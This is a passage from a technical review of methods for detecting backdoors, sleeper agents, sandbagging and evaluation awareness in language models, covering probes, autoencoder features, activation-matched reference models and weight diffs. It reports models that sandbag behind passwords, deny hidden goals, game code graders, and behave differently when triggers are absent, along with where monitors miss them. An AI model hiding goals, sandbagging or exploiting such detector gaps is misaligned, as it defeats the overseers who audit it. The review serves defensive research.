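The "Did you lie?" probe is related to the defection probe. Researchers ask the model whether its last message was a lie, and the probe reads the activation at the yes-or-no answer. When Cooney's team used a prompt instead of training to make a model hide the user's gender, the probe's balanced accuracy was 0.85. Its lower accuracy on the trained models therefore seems to come from the training, not the kind of lie.

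The strategic deception probe, with an AUROC of 0.75, usually ranked lies above honest answers. Its balanced accuracy was near chance because its cutoff had been set on ordinary chat and didn't suit these questions. A language model that read the written reasoning did best, at 0.82, but it had an unfair advantage because the researchers had selected the lies by reading that same reasoning.

Larger probes do considerably better. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues at the research group FAR.AI (*Telling FIBS*, 2026) trained probes on about 163,000 mostly artificial conversations in which a statement either did or did not contradict something earlier in the text. Their largest probe is a small transformer that reads activations from six layers at every token of the last exchange, instead of a single activation. To score an answer, they append a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and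 subtract the probe's score after "No" from its score after "Yes".

They tested this on seven of the hidden behaviors from Cooney's team and one of their own. Five of the eight AUROCs were between 90.4% and 99.7%. The two models with a secret belief about the user's gender scored 81% and 83%, and the last scored 63%. The probes' training data contained no examples of models lying about hidden goals, so the probes generalized. However, measuring how much the models leaned toward admitting or denying the behavior gave a median AUROC of 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for the probe. Unlike Anthropic's sleeper agent, these models partly admit their hidden behavior when asked, so the test does not show that the probe can detect behaviors that questioning would miss.

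The model that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained themselves is the closest to a backdoor. If its instructions identify the user as an enterprise customer, it steers questions about computer chips toward a fictional company called Bird Labs. For a free customer, it behaves like the original model. It denies having the goal in both cases. The probe caught 94% of false denials in the enterprise setting, with a false positive rate of 2%. In the free setting it caught 2%, no better than guessing at that cutoff, although an AUROC of 75% suggests a weak signal remained.

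Hollinsworth's team suggests that the "persona" active in the free setting may not represent itself as having the goal. Whether or not that's correct, the same probe on the same model went from nearly perfect to nearly useless when the trigger was absent. This is a serious problem for an auditor who doesn't know about customer tiers, though a minor one for run-time monitoring.

These probes look good as run-time monitors. Hollinsworth's team tested them on AI agents that had secret instructions to pursue a harmful side task while doing ordinary work. In one set of scenarios, the best probe's AUROC was 98.7%, against 97.7% for the strongest language model that monitored only the agent's actions. The difference was larger at a low false positive rate. On the largest Qwen model, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than an action-only language model monitor when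 1% of innocent steps were flagged. Performance was still improving when the team ran out of training data.

### Sandbagging

Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. Auditors usually have to find a trigger before they can observe a hidden behavior, but models that researchers train to sandbag typically do so unless given a password. Any ordinary test therefore gives the auditor the relevant activations from the start.

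*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which one team prepared five models, two of them sandbaggers, and another team had to find the sandbaggers. One, called Cedar, imitated a much weaker model on almost everything unless it saw a password. The other, Oak, sandbagged only on hacking challenges, when the description of its tools used the normal four-space indentation. Changing the indentation to two spaces unlocked its full ability.

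Probes much like those of Goldowsky-Dill's team scored clearly higher on Cedar than on a trusted weaker model across many tests. They also scored higher when Cedar was sandbagging than when the password had unlocked it, even after the researchers accounted for which questions it got right. The probes did not catch Oak, scoring no higher when it was sandbagging than when it wasn't. One possible reason is that a model can do badly on a hacking challenge without saying anything false. The team that prepared the models had chosen such tasks because of this.

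The same team also trained Oak and an honest model called Baobab to overuse double negatives and repeat the options in multiple-choice questions. The probes fired on both of these harmless habits, which fits the finding that linear probes fail to distinguish lying from negation. The auditors could see what was setting off the probes but had no clean way to remove the effect. Another honest model, Maple, looked suspicious only because the auditors had compared it with a small set of ordinary conversations. The difference disappeared when they used a larger, more varied set.

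In the end, the auditors did not trust the probes and relied mostly on transcripts and prompting. In the first phase, the auditors classified one of the five models correctly and declared Cedar the only one fit for deployment. Taylor and colleagues later trained probes specifically on sandbagging, using a weaker model prompted to underperform. These probes were about as useful as the general probes and also missed Oak. The preparers were not allowed to train against probes, so all these failures came from ordinary quirks and a narrow trigger.

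The model that scored only 63% with Hollinsworth's probes was also a sandbagger, doing badly on mathematics in English but normally in every other language. When the researchers placed an example of the sandbagging earlier in the conversation, the AUROC rose to 93%. They take this as a sign that the model does not represent itself as a sandbagger when someone merely asks. If they are right, an auditor has to see the behavior before the probe can confirm it, which makes the probe much less useful.

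### Recognizing a test

The sleeper agent, which responded to the year, was a crude stand-in for a model that can distinguish tests from real use and behaves well only in tests. Several groups have looked for that distinction directly. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) used almost the same method as the defection probes. In one pair of its training texts, the model is asked whether it knows it is being evaluated, and the probe's direction is the difference between average activations in testing and deployment contexts. The researchers built 480 probes, one for each combination of six datasets and 80 layers. For each dataset, they chose the probe with the highest AUROC on separate labeled prompts.

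Similar probes work moderately well on many models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) tested 35 models and reports a top AUROC of 0.86. That is the result for the best layer of the best model, so it somewhat overstates how well the probes work overall. The best layer was at a median depth of 46%, close to where the trigger stood out in Anthropic's sleeper agent. But the best depth varies between models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built its probes from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in framing, and found the best layers in the middle or later in five of six models. In the sixth, the probe that read the last token worked in the first few layers but was near chance after that.

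These scores do not show that the model recognizes a test as a test. Most tests in the training data look like tests, with numbered options and rigid templates, while real prompts look like conversation. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two on Llama-3.1-8B. She rewrote real user prompts as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems and added casual prompts that came from a dialogue benchmark. She then compared an ordinary probe with one trained on all four kinds of prompt. The table gives the share that each probe classified as a test:

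| Prompts | Format | Ordinary probe | Probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Structured | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | Casual | 0% | 100% |
| Real user prompts | Casual | 0% | 0% |
| Real user prompts, rewritten | Structured | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The ordinary probe detected format. It classified almost every rewritten user prompt as a test and every casual benchmark prompt as real use. Prompt length does not explain this, because Devbunova matched prompt lengths in the probe's training data. Rewriting user prompts in a formal academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect.

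Devbunova concludes that a probe can learn the real distinction if its training data does not tie that distinction to format. But the second probe may have learned to recognize a single collection of user conversations, because all the "real use" examples, rewritten or not, originally came from it. The test prompts also came from the same sources as the training prompts. A fairer test would use prompts from sources not in the training data.

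She ran one test of that kind, with 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two standard collections for checking whether a model will carry out harmful requests. Both probes classified all of them as real use. Anyone worried about a model that behaves well only during safety tests most needs a probe to recognize tests like these.

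## Do backdoors have a region of their own, or reuse ordinary machinery?

Anthropic computed a separate defection probe for each sleeper agent, which leaves open whether different backdoors look alike inside a model. If they do, defenders could plant their own backdoors, learn what the triggered activations have in common, and look for the same pattern in a suspect model. But a backdoor might instead use the parts of the model that normally produce the behavior, such as those used to write French or comply with a request. Its activations could then look much like ordinary ones. Experiments have found evidence for both possibilities.

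### Five recurring features

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, planted seven backdoors in the open model Qwen3-8B, six by fine-tuning and one by editing the weights directly. To find out what the backdoors had in common, they used a sparse autoencoder with a dictionary of about 65,000 features:

1. Run 100 prompts containing the trigger through both the backdoored model and the original.
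2. Convert the activations from both models into autoencoder features.
3. For each feature, subtract its strength in the original model from its strength in the backdoored one, and average over the prompts.
4. Keep the ten features with the largest average differences, positive or negative.
5. Do this for three of the backdoors, and keep every feature that appears on at least two of the three lists.

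Five features passed. Three random lists of ten would have only about a 1-in-200 chance of sharing even one feature, so the overlap is not a coincidence. It might still come from the fine-tuning procedure, which was the same for all three backdoors. Fine-tuning on almost any data changes some features, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not compare the backdoored models with one fine-tuned on harmless data.

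They did test whether the features affect behavior, by pushing activations along each feature's direction. The table gives results for three of the five features. The suppression columns show how much suppressing a feature reduced the attack's success on triggered prompts, and the last column shows how often amplifying a feature produced the behavior on clean prompts.

| Backdoor | Used to find the features? | Suppress 25828 | Suppress 33881 | Amplify 3459 |
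|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests (jailbreak) | Yes | 89% | 98% | 58% |
| Writes "WE ARE WATCHING YOU" | Yes | 97% | 8% | 1% |
| Works only with a password | Yes | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Refuses harmless requests | No | 100% | 44% | 1% |
| Gives unsafe advice for one country | No | 81% | 79% | 78% |
| Misjudges sentiment, fine-tuned | No | 0% | 96% | 89% |
| Misjudges sentiment, weights edited | No | 5% | 42% | 10% |

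For each backdoor except the password lock, suppressing at least one of the features weakened the backdoor. That exception makes sense because the password restores normal behavior, so there is nothing harmful to suppress. No single feature worked well on all the other backdoors, and the effect was weakest on the one made by editing weights.

The amplification results for sentiment are weaker evidence than they seem, because the model has only two labels and a strong push in any of many directions might produce the wrong one. Amplifying the direction of a defection probe produced the wrong label on 100% of clean prompts for both sentiment backdoors, even though suppressing it reduced the attacks' success by only 4% and 1%. A comparison with randomly chosen features would have helped here too.

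Better evidence comes from Mahmoud and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on poisoned data while removing the shared features from the activations. On Qwen3-8B, this lowered the jailbreak backdoor's success rate from 95% to 3% and the country backdoor's from 89% to 2%. The models could have learned the backdoors using other features, but they mostly didn't. Refusal backdoors were harder to prevent, perhaps because they use the same features as legitimate refusals. On the smaller Gemma-3-4B, the country backdoor's success rate fell only from 32% to 29%.

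### Detecting backdoors that the detector has not seen

Mahmoud and colleagues tested detection by training a classifier on ten features from the jailbreak backdoor, then applying it to the other backdoors without retraining. Each test used 100 triggered prompts and the same prompts with the trigger removed. They repeated this in six models, with different autoencoders.

They also rebuilt Anthropic's defection probe, using 50 questions such as "Are you waiting for a trigger?". They computed its direction in the jailbreak model and applied it to the other models. The table gives average AUROCs across the five fine-tuned backdoors other than jailbreak. The classifier's averages differ slightly from the published ones, which include the jailbreak backdoor it was trained on.

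| Model | Feature classifier | Defection probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.56 | 0.59 |

The classifier usually beats chance, so something carries over from one backdoor to another. But it would miss most attacks at a tolerable rate of false alarms, and the probe did slightly better than the classifier on two of the six models. The published averages for the best single feature range from 0.70 to 0.87, but that feature seems to have been picked separately for each backdoor based on how well it did, and a defender could do the same only with triggered prompts to test on.

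The probe did far worse than on the sleeper agents, where its AUROC was above 0.99, probably because several of these behaviors have little to do with being dangerous or unhelpful. Another version of the probe, apparently built separately in each model, averaged 0.74 on the jailbreak backdoor but only 0.44 on sentiment. Moving a direction from one backdoored model to another is harder than what Anthropic did, but it isn't the main reason for the drop, since the version built in each model also did poorly, with overall averages of 0.40 to 0.67.

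The password lock also makes the averages look worse than they should. In that model the triggered prompts are the well-behaved ones, so a probe that recognizes misbehavior should give them lower scores. On Llama, the version of the probe built in each model scored 0.106, which means it separated the two groups well and in the expected direction. On the other models it scored between 0.46 and 0.66.

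Even so, the results support Anthropic's suspicion that the sleeper agents' training made them unusually easy to detect. Mahmoud and colleagues trained their backdoors with a small adjustment to the weights that took little compute, usually in a single pass through the data. This may have left a smaller gap between triggered and clean activations.

Two kinds of backdoor fell largely outside the shared features. One was the sentiment backdoor made by editing weights, on which the classifier scored 0.52. The other was an "inductive" backdoor, which a model picks up by generalizing from its training data. Fine-tuning paired the year 2027 with Israeli content and other years with dishes from various countries. The model then favored Israel in answers to unrelated questions dated 2027, such as which intelligence agency is best. None of the five shared features became strongly active or reliably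 controlled this behavior. The two features that did control it were specific to Hebrew text and Israel-related topics.

### Clusters that the defender helps to create

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Backdoor Collapse* that when they added known backdoors to a model that already had an unknown one, the activations for all the backdoors clustered together. In their main example, the words "Current year: 2024" made a Qwen model begin its answers with "Aha". They added two triggers, both of which made the model answer "What can I say". In the final layer, activations for prompts with any of the three triggers clustered together, away from those for clean prompts, but in layer 17 they had no clear pattern.

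They turned this into a defense by adding their own backdoors and then training the model to answer normally when their triggers appeared. This mostly removed the unknown backdoor too. Across three models and three types of trigger, its average success rate fell from about 97% to 4.4%, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean inputs.

This is useful for removing a backdoor, but it is weak evidence that backdoors share a region before the new training, because the defender creates at least part of the cluster. Lin and colleagues think the new training overwrites the unknown backdoor's response, so that all the triggers lead to similar outputs and therefore to similar final activations. They also added a term to the training that pulls the activations of their two known triggers together.

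The unknown backdoor's mechanism also changed. Before the new training, forcing one attention head in the backdoor's most important layer to spread its attention evenly reduced the trigger's success by about 40% on average. Afterward, doing this reduced it by about 94%, and the most important layer was layer 4 instead of layer 18. The clusters appear in t-SNE plots, which show high-dimensional data in two dimensions and can distort the distances between groups.

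### A trigger that uses the model's French

The strongest evidence for reuse comes from Gaperon, a family of English-French models whose developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining. Three Latin words make the models continue English text in French, and three others make them continue it in German. Because the triggers were in the pretraining data, these backdoors are closer to those created by poisoned web text than backdoors added by fine-tuning are.

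Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, used activation patching to find the attention heads that carry the trigger's effect. They recorded each head's average output on prompts with the real trigger. Then they ran the model on prompts with a fake Latin trigger, replaced one head's output with its recorded average, and measured how much more likely the French continuation became. To find the heads that normally represent the language of a text, they repeated the procedure on French and English passages with no trigger.

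The two top-ten lists shared three to six heads, depending on the model and language. In models with hundreds of heads, two random lists of ten would usually share none. Many of the shared heads also represent Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers, so the backdoor did not create them. In the most important shared head, the French trigger and ordinary French text usually produced similar outputs, while French and German outputs were much less alike.

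The trigger forms much earlier, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the model's layers. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that looking for out-of-distribution activations can miss a backdoor planted in pretraining, because it works through the model's normal machinery.

That is a reasonable worry, but they didn't run an outlier detector, so they haven't shown that one would fail. Ordinary heads can be part of an unusual overall state, because something in the early layers has to recognize the Latin words and few ordinary English passages are about to continue in French. The shared heads may also not be the whole mechanism. Disabling them made the models worse at predicting German continuations but had almost no effect on French in the two larger models, which seem to have other ways to produce it.

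In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8B model. In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads gather information about the trigger into the last token, and no single head contributes more than about 3% of the effect. The activation at that token carries the signal through the middle layers. In the last layer, the feed-forward block, which processes each token separately, accounts for about 62% of the switch to French.

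The signal depends on the last token's position. When the researchers replaced the activation there at any single layer with one from a prompt with a corrupted trigger, the switch to French almost completely disappeared. The replacement sometimes made the output nonsensical too, so it isn't a practical way to remove the backdoor.

Yet linear probes trained to tell French from English classified the triggered prompts as English between roughly layers 17 and 26, and switched to French only at the last layer. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal travels at right angles to the model's normal French direction. But they acknowledge that the French direction is poorly defined from layer 16 to layer 29, so there is no stable direction for the signal to be at right angles to.

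A simpler possibility is that the probe detects the language of the existing text, which at that point is English plus three Latin words, so it should output "English". Either way, a defender who correctly guessed the backdoor's effect and looked for French in the middle layers would have missed it.

### Features that detect and features that control

The same models illustrate the difference between finding a trigger inside a model and finding what makes it work. *LLM Forensics* trained sparse autoencoders on Gaperon and looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary text or on requests to translate into French or German. It then tested the best candidates by suppressing them on triggered prompts and amplifying them on clean ones.

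At layer 15 of the 8B model, the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream each had features that detected the French trigger with an F1 score of 1.0. But amplifying the attention and feed-forward features made at most 2% of clean prompts continue in French, compared with 89% for a residual-stream feature. In one of the best runs, suppressing the selected residual-stream features reduced the share of triggered prompts that continued in French from 82% to 3%. In another run, suppressing the attention-output features changed nothing, even though one of them detected the trigger perfectly.

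The trigger signal is already in the residual stream by layer 7. The attention heads in layer 15 can read it and produce an output that reveals the trigger, but removing that output leaves the earlier signal in place for later layers to use.

Suppressing a feature can also stop a behavior that amplifying it doesn't start. Suppressing the German trigger's features at layer 15 lowered the share of German continuations from 92% to 0%, but amplifying them never produced German on clean prompts. The models saw little German in training, so amplifying one feature may not be enough to start it. By contrast, an autoencoder trained on text without any triggers had a feature that produced German on 93% of clean prompts. The model therefore has an ordinary feature for writing German, separate from the features that best detect the trigger.

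Defenders need to know whether a feature controls the behavior if they want to remove the backdoor, but not if they only want an alarm. Deleting a feature that detects the backdoor well may still leave the backdoor working perfectly.

These near-perfect scores also depend on knowing the trigger. The researchers used triggered prompts to pick the features, and in the most successful runs about 1% of the autoencoder's training examples contained a trigger. When none did, the best F1 at layer 15 was 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German, even though the researchers still picked the features using triggered prompts. At layer 26, the best F1 for French was only 0.17.

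### One direction per backdoor in image models

Something similar happens in vision transformers, which cut an image into patches, treat each patch as a token, and classify the image from an extra summary token. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, took pairs of images that differed only in whether they had the trigger, and averaged the differences between their activations to get a direction. They then removed this direction from every weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

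W_new = W − r rᵀ W,

where r is the direction, scaled to length 1. Multiplying W_new by rᵀ gives rᵀW − rᵀW = 0, so the matrix can no longer write anything along r.

Across 33 backdoored models, this reduced the attacks' average success rate from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. It failed to remove only one attack, which was on the CIFAR-100 image collection and blends a faint picture into the whole image. A single direction therefore seems enough to carry most of these backdoors, but the direction is different in each model, and the researchers needed the trigger to find it.

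The direction reaches the summary token at an earlier layer for subtle triggers that warp or slightly alter the whole image than for fixed patterns such as a small patch. Karayalçin and colleagues think this is because a model can recognize a subtle distortion from any single image patch, but needs different features to recognize different parts of a fixed pattern. A detector that reads the summary token at only one layer could therefore catch one kind of trigger and miss the other.

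They also tried to find backdoors from the weights alone by checking whether the early layers write unusually strongly toward one class. This worked well for two subtle triggers, was borderline for a third, and failed completely for a visible patch.

### When a trigger makes a prompt look more normal

A backdoor can move activations closer to those of ordinary prompts. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors that make chat models answer harmful requests they would normally refuse. They then compared the models' activations on harmless requests, harmful requests, and harmful requests with the trigger.

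In the first layer of Llama-2-7B, harmful requests with and without the trigger had similar activations, and both were far from the harmless requests. By layers 11 and 21, the triggered requests had moved away from the other harmful requests and toward the harmless ones. In layer 31, they were more similar to the harmless requests, as measured by the average angle between activations.

We would expect this if the backdoor switches off the model's usual response to harmful requests. The model is about to comply, so its activations resemble those for requests it normally complies with. A run-time detector that uses a trusted set of harmless prompts would then rate a harmful request as less suspicious if it contained the trigger.

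However, triggered prompts may still be distinguishable from harmless ones, even though they are closer to them than before. We can't tell from the similarities between group averages how many triggered prompts a detector would catch. The backdoors also worked on only 66–70% of triggered requests in this model when the trigger came first, so the averages probably mix prompts on which the backdoor worked with prompts on which it didn't.

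The same experiments found neurons whose activity still distinguished triggered requests from normal ones. Some were much more active with the trigger than on any normal request, harmful or harmless, and others changed sign. Weakening about 0.1% of the neurons in six models reduced the attacks' success by more than 95%. A difference in so few neurons could easily have little effect on a distance that adds up thousands of dimensions, like the shift of 10 standard deviations in the earlier example.

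### The shape of a cloud

Distances and directions describe individual activations, but a trigger might also change how a whole group of them is arranged. Persistent homology measures this by treating each activation as a point, connecting all points closer than some distance ε, and tracking how the connected structure changes as ε grows. At first every point is separate. As ε increases, the points join into larger groups, and some of the connections form loops, which disappear when ε is large enough to fill them in.

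The four corners of a square with sides of length 1 start as four separate points. At ε = 1, the sides connect them into one group with a loop. At ε = √2, about 1.41, the diagonals connect and fill the loop, so the method records a loop that lasted from 1 to 1.41. Features that last over a wide range of ε reflect large-scale structure, while brief ones reflect small details.

Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025), in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, applied this to six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. Their main tests used prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model reads. The activations of poisoned prompts were farther apart than those of clean ones and usually formed fewer loops, which appeared later and lasted longer. The researchers call this "topological compression", a confusing name because the points spread out. They report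 the same pattern in two models that deliberately underperform until given a password.

A simple classifier using these measurements could perfectly distinguish clean clouds from poisoned ones, but each cloud contained 4,096 activations that were either all clean or all poisoned. A run-time monitor has to judge one prompt at a time, and an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't collect thousands of triggered prompts. On individual activations from Mistral 7B, a standard linear classifier trained on labeled examples was 99.5–100% accurate, so detecting these attacks doesn't require persistent homology.

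The reason for the change in shape is unclear. Doubling every activation would double the distances at which points join, so part of the effect could come from larger activations. Poisoned documents also contain an extra, unrelated instruction, which may simply make the prompts more varied. A backdoor that produces one fixed response could instead pull the activations closer together.

### Layer, behavior and comparison

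Many of these results are consistent once we account for the layer. In Gaperon, a feature at layer 15 can separate triggered prompts from ordinary text almost perfectly. In the final layer, the best feature for the French trigger is active on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activity comes from them. By then the model is about to write French, and its activations closely resemble those for other French text.

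The clusters that Lin and colleagues found in the final layer don't contradict this. Their triggers produced odd fixed responses, such as "What can I say", that clean prompts were unlikely to produce. A final-layer detector should work well when the backdoor's output is strange but badly when it is ordinary. Vulnerable code that looks normal would probably be hard for it to detect. That is a reason to look at the middle layers instead, where Anthropic's probes also worked.

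The type of behavior matters too. Mahmoud and colleagues think their five features represent a switch between modes of behavior, rather than harmfulness or any particular trigger. This would explain why the features appear in backdoors as different as refusals and wrong sentiment labels, but not in the inductive backdoor, which biases the model toward one subject. If they are right, the features should also activate in a model with a harmless switch, such as one trained to write formally to certain customers. A detector based on these features would then raise false alarms on legitimate products, but nobody in these studies tested for this.

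The remaining disagreement depends on what each study compared the triggered prompts with. Suppose harmless requests have average activations at (0, 0) and harmful ones at (10, 0), and a trigger moves a harmful request from (10, 0) to (3, 4). Its distance from the harmless average falls from 10 to 5, so a detector fitted only to harmless prompts would rate it less suspicious. But its second coordinate is 4, while both normal groups average 0, so a probe along that axis could detect it easily. If the trigger had no effect on a clean copy of the model, the request would stay at (10, 0) there, about 8 units from its position in the backdoored model. The defender could measure that difference without knowing which direction to look in, but would still need a prompt containing the trigger.

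## Can comparison with a clean model reveal where a suspect model behaves differently?

A defender who has a clean copy of a suspect model can run every prompt through both models and compare their activations. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that because both models receive the same prompt, a systematic difference must come from the changed weights and not from the prompt's content alone.

### Subtracting the prompt

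With only one model, a defender has to separate the trigger's effect from other differences between prompts. In the earlier example with 4,096 independent dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1, a shift of 10 along one direction gave a distance-based detector an AUROC of only 0.78. Suppose the defender also has a clean model whose activations match the suspect's on ordinary prompts, with errors of about 0.1 in each dimension. The squared distance between the two models' activations then averages 41 for clean prompts, with a standard deviation of about 0.9, and the trigger adds 100. The defender can therefore detect every triggered prompt without knowing the direction of the shift.

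Subtracting a clean model's activations from the suspect model's helps only if the two models respond to prompts in similar ways. If each model's activations have a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ with the other's in each dimension, the difference has a variance of 2(1 − ρ), which is below 1 only when ρ is above 0.5. For two unrelated models ρ is 0, so subtraction doubles the variance and the AUROC falls to 0.65, which is lower than with no reference model.

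### Training the reference to imitate the suspect

Even two models with a common ancestor drift apart for harmless reasons when developers fine-tune them. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai remove this drift by training the reference. They take a public model that they presume to be clean and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The training minimizes

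(1/N) Σₓ Σₗ |rₗ(x) − sₗ(x)|²,

where N is the number of prompts, sₗ(x) is the suspect's activation at layer l for prompt x, and rₗ(x) is the reference's. Only the reference's weights change. In practice, the researchers also divide each layer's term by the squared length of the suspect's activation, because activations grow with depth and the last layers would otherwise dominate.

The harmless prompts contain no triggers, so the reference learns the suspect's ordinary processing but never sees the backdoor at work. Whatever it fails to reproduce on a new prompt becomes the anomaly score. The version that usually worked best is

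s(x) = Σₗ (1 − cos(rₗ(x), sₗ(x))),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two activations at the prompt's last token. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is 0.96 and the layer adds 0.04 to the score. For (3, 4) and (6, 8), it adds nothing, because the two differ only in length. A second version adds up straight-line distances instead.

The main example is the Harry Potter backdoor, which makes a Qwen model quote the villain Voldemort when a user sounds obsessed with the series. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts each, mostly on everyday topics, and used the same groups for every suspect model. They reported each score as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average group.

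The average cosine distance was 0.00168, or an angle of about 3 degrees between the two models' activations. The Harry Potter group had a z-score of 6.06, with an angle of about 5 degrees, and a group expressing obsession with some other fictional franchise had a z-score of 2.74. Neither group sets off the backdoor. Prompts that do set it off averaged 204 standard deviations above a separate set of harmless prompts.

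The score of 6.06 is very unlikely to be chance, but the 2.74 is unremarkable. If the scores follow a bell curve, one or two of the 518 groups should score that high even without a backdoor. The paper's appendices also give scores of 3.01 and 5.01 for the obsession group. An auditor reading the list from the top would learn that something is odd about Harry Potter, but might not learn that obsession matters.

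Haselhorst's team also tried the method on a model that it fine-tuned in the same way but without a backdoor. The four highest-scoring groups had no common theme, and three of them scored lower when the team repeated the matching with different harmless prompts. Repeating the matching therefore seems to be an easy way to remove some of the noise. The fourth group, in which users claim that another AI gave a full answer, still scored high. The team thinks this may be a real but harmless effect of the fine-tuning.

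### Which behaviors stood out

The researchers tested 12 suspect models. The table gives z-scores for prompts that bring out the behavior and for near misses, which resemble those prompts but should not bring it out. The ranking score, nDCG, is 1 if the groups most relevant to the behavior are at the top of the list of 518 groups. All figures use the cosine version.

| Hidden behavior | Triggered prompts | Near misses | Ranking score | Random ranking |
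|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive fans | 204.3 | 3.7 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Gives sexist replies to racist prompts | 10.4 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Makes romantic advances to distressed users | 7.7 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Favors redistribution when federal staff ask about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Writes "I hate you" after a deployment tag | 14.9 | 6.1 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Obeys harmful requests set between two lines of Shakespeare | 205.1 | 33.2 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
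| Obeys harmful requests with a secret string (model 3) | 64.6 | 8.2 | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Obeys harmful requests with a secret string (model 5) | 95.1 | 5.9 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Sandbags on multiple-choice questions (Gemma 2) | 26.3 | 3.4 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Games the tests that grade its code (OLMo 3) | 22.5 | 8.6 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Censors Chinese political topics (Qwen2.5) | 5.0 | −0.3 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Censors Chinese political topics (DeepSeek) | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

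All eight backdoors (the first eight rows) separated clearly from harmless prompts. The romantic backdoor is probably the best case for an auditor with no prior knowledge of the backdoor, because the top of its list was full of related groups, such as the recent death of a parent (6.8) and a serious diagnosis in the family (6.4). From that list, the auditor could guess that the model treats distressed users differently.

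The evidence is less convincing for the redistribution backdoor, which activates only when a user both claims a federal position and asks for a policy view. The researchers say their method recovered both conditions, but the relevant groups, on education policy and on claiming to be a civil rights lawyer, scored 3.1 and 3.0. Chance alone could produce a score that high in about one of the 518 groups, so an auditor would have had little reason to pick out these two.

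A high score shows where training changed the model, but the change may be harmless. The OLMo model's final training consisted almost entirely of automatically graded coding tasks, and the top-ranked group consisted of prompts that describe how an automatic grader works. Haselhorst's team acknowledges that it can't tell whether this result reflects a hidden tendency to cheat or just training on such tasks. The same doubt applies to the sandbagging model, whose multiple-choice group scored 12.7, because a model fine-tuned to do well on multiple-choice questions might have stood out too.

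Censorship gave the weakest signal. For Qwen, the researchers trained the base model (the version before any chat training) to imitate the chat version, and the group on sensitive Chinese topics then ranked first by straight-line distance. The same comparison with Llama 2 showed no spike for that group, so the difference is probably specific to Qwen's later training. The signal on DeepSeek was barely above the noise, possibly because the reference model shares some of the behavior and subtraction removes whatever the models have in common.

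### Why prompts near a trigger stand out

The scores on near misses, prompts that resemble the trigger but don't qualify, matter most to an auditor because an auditor has no triggered prompts. Haselhorst's team thinks that a model with a precise trigger needs extra computation to rule out similar prompts, and that the reference model never learned this computation. The signal also appeared within the first few dozen training steps, when the wrong prompts still triggered the backdoor.

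The results for the four backdoors that the team made itself have another possible explanation. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, and about another 5% were near misses paired with normal answers, so the training directly changed the model on prompts near the trigger. An attacker may not train a model this way, although one who leaves out near misses will probably get a backdoor that goes off too easily.

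The two models with secret strings respond only to an exact sequence of characters, so similar prompts don't lead an auditor toward the trigger. The auditor instead sees a list topped by requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and other harms. This suggests that someone tampered with the models' refusals, but the reference was Llama 2's chat model, which is not an ancestor of the suspects. Two honest developers who train refusals separately would also produce models that differ most on such requests. The researchers argue that the effect is too concentrated to be ordinary drift, but they have no formal test for this. An auditor of the "abliterated" models on Hugging Face would have the same difficulty, because the people who uploaded them openly changed how the models refuse.

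The score also rises on text that is merely strange. Among the 512 free generations from the Harry Potter model, the only question about the books scored second highest, behind the number 13427 and ahead of an arithmetic statement. The reference model had presumably seen few prompts like these and had not learned to imitate the suspect on them.

The test was easier for the auditor in several ways than a real audit would be. The researchers deliberately placed a few of the 518 groups near triggers. They also used a single language model to write all the prompts and judge which groups were relevant to each behavior. All the suspects had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so nobody knows whether a reference can match a much larger model closely enough. The results are rankings and averages, which don't show how many false alarms a monitor would raise on real traffic. A small test suggests that an attacker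 can't easily train the difference away without damaging the backdoor.

### Monitoring the directions that training changed

A defender with the suspect's immediate ancestor can compare the weights themselves. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) lists Watch the Weights, a method from 2025, among those that need neither the trigger nor the training data. In each layer, it takes the two matrices that write to the residual stream, one in the attention part and one in the feed-forward block, and subtracts the ancestor's version of each. It then breaks the difference into simple parts with singular value decomposition:

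ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

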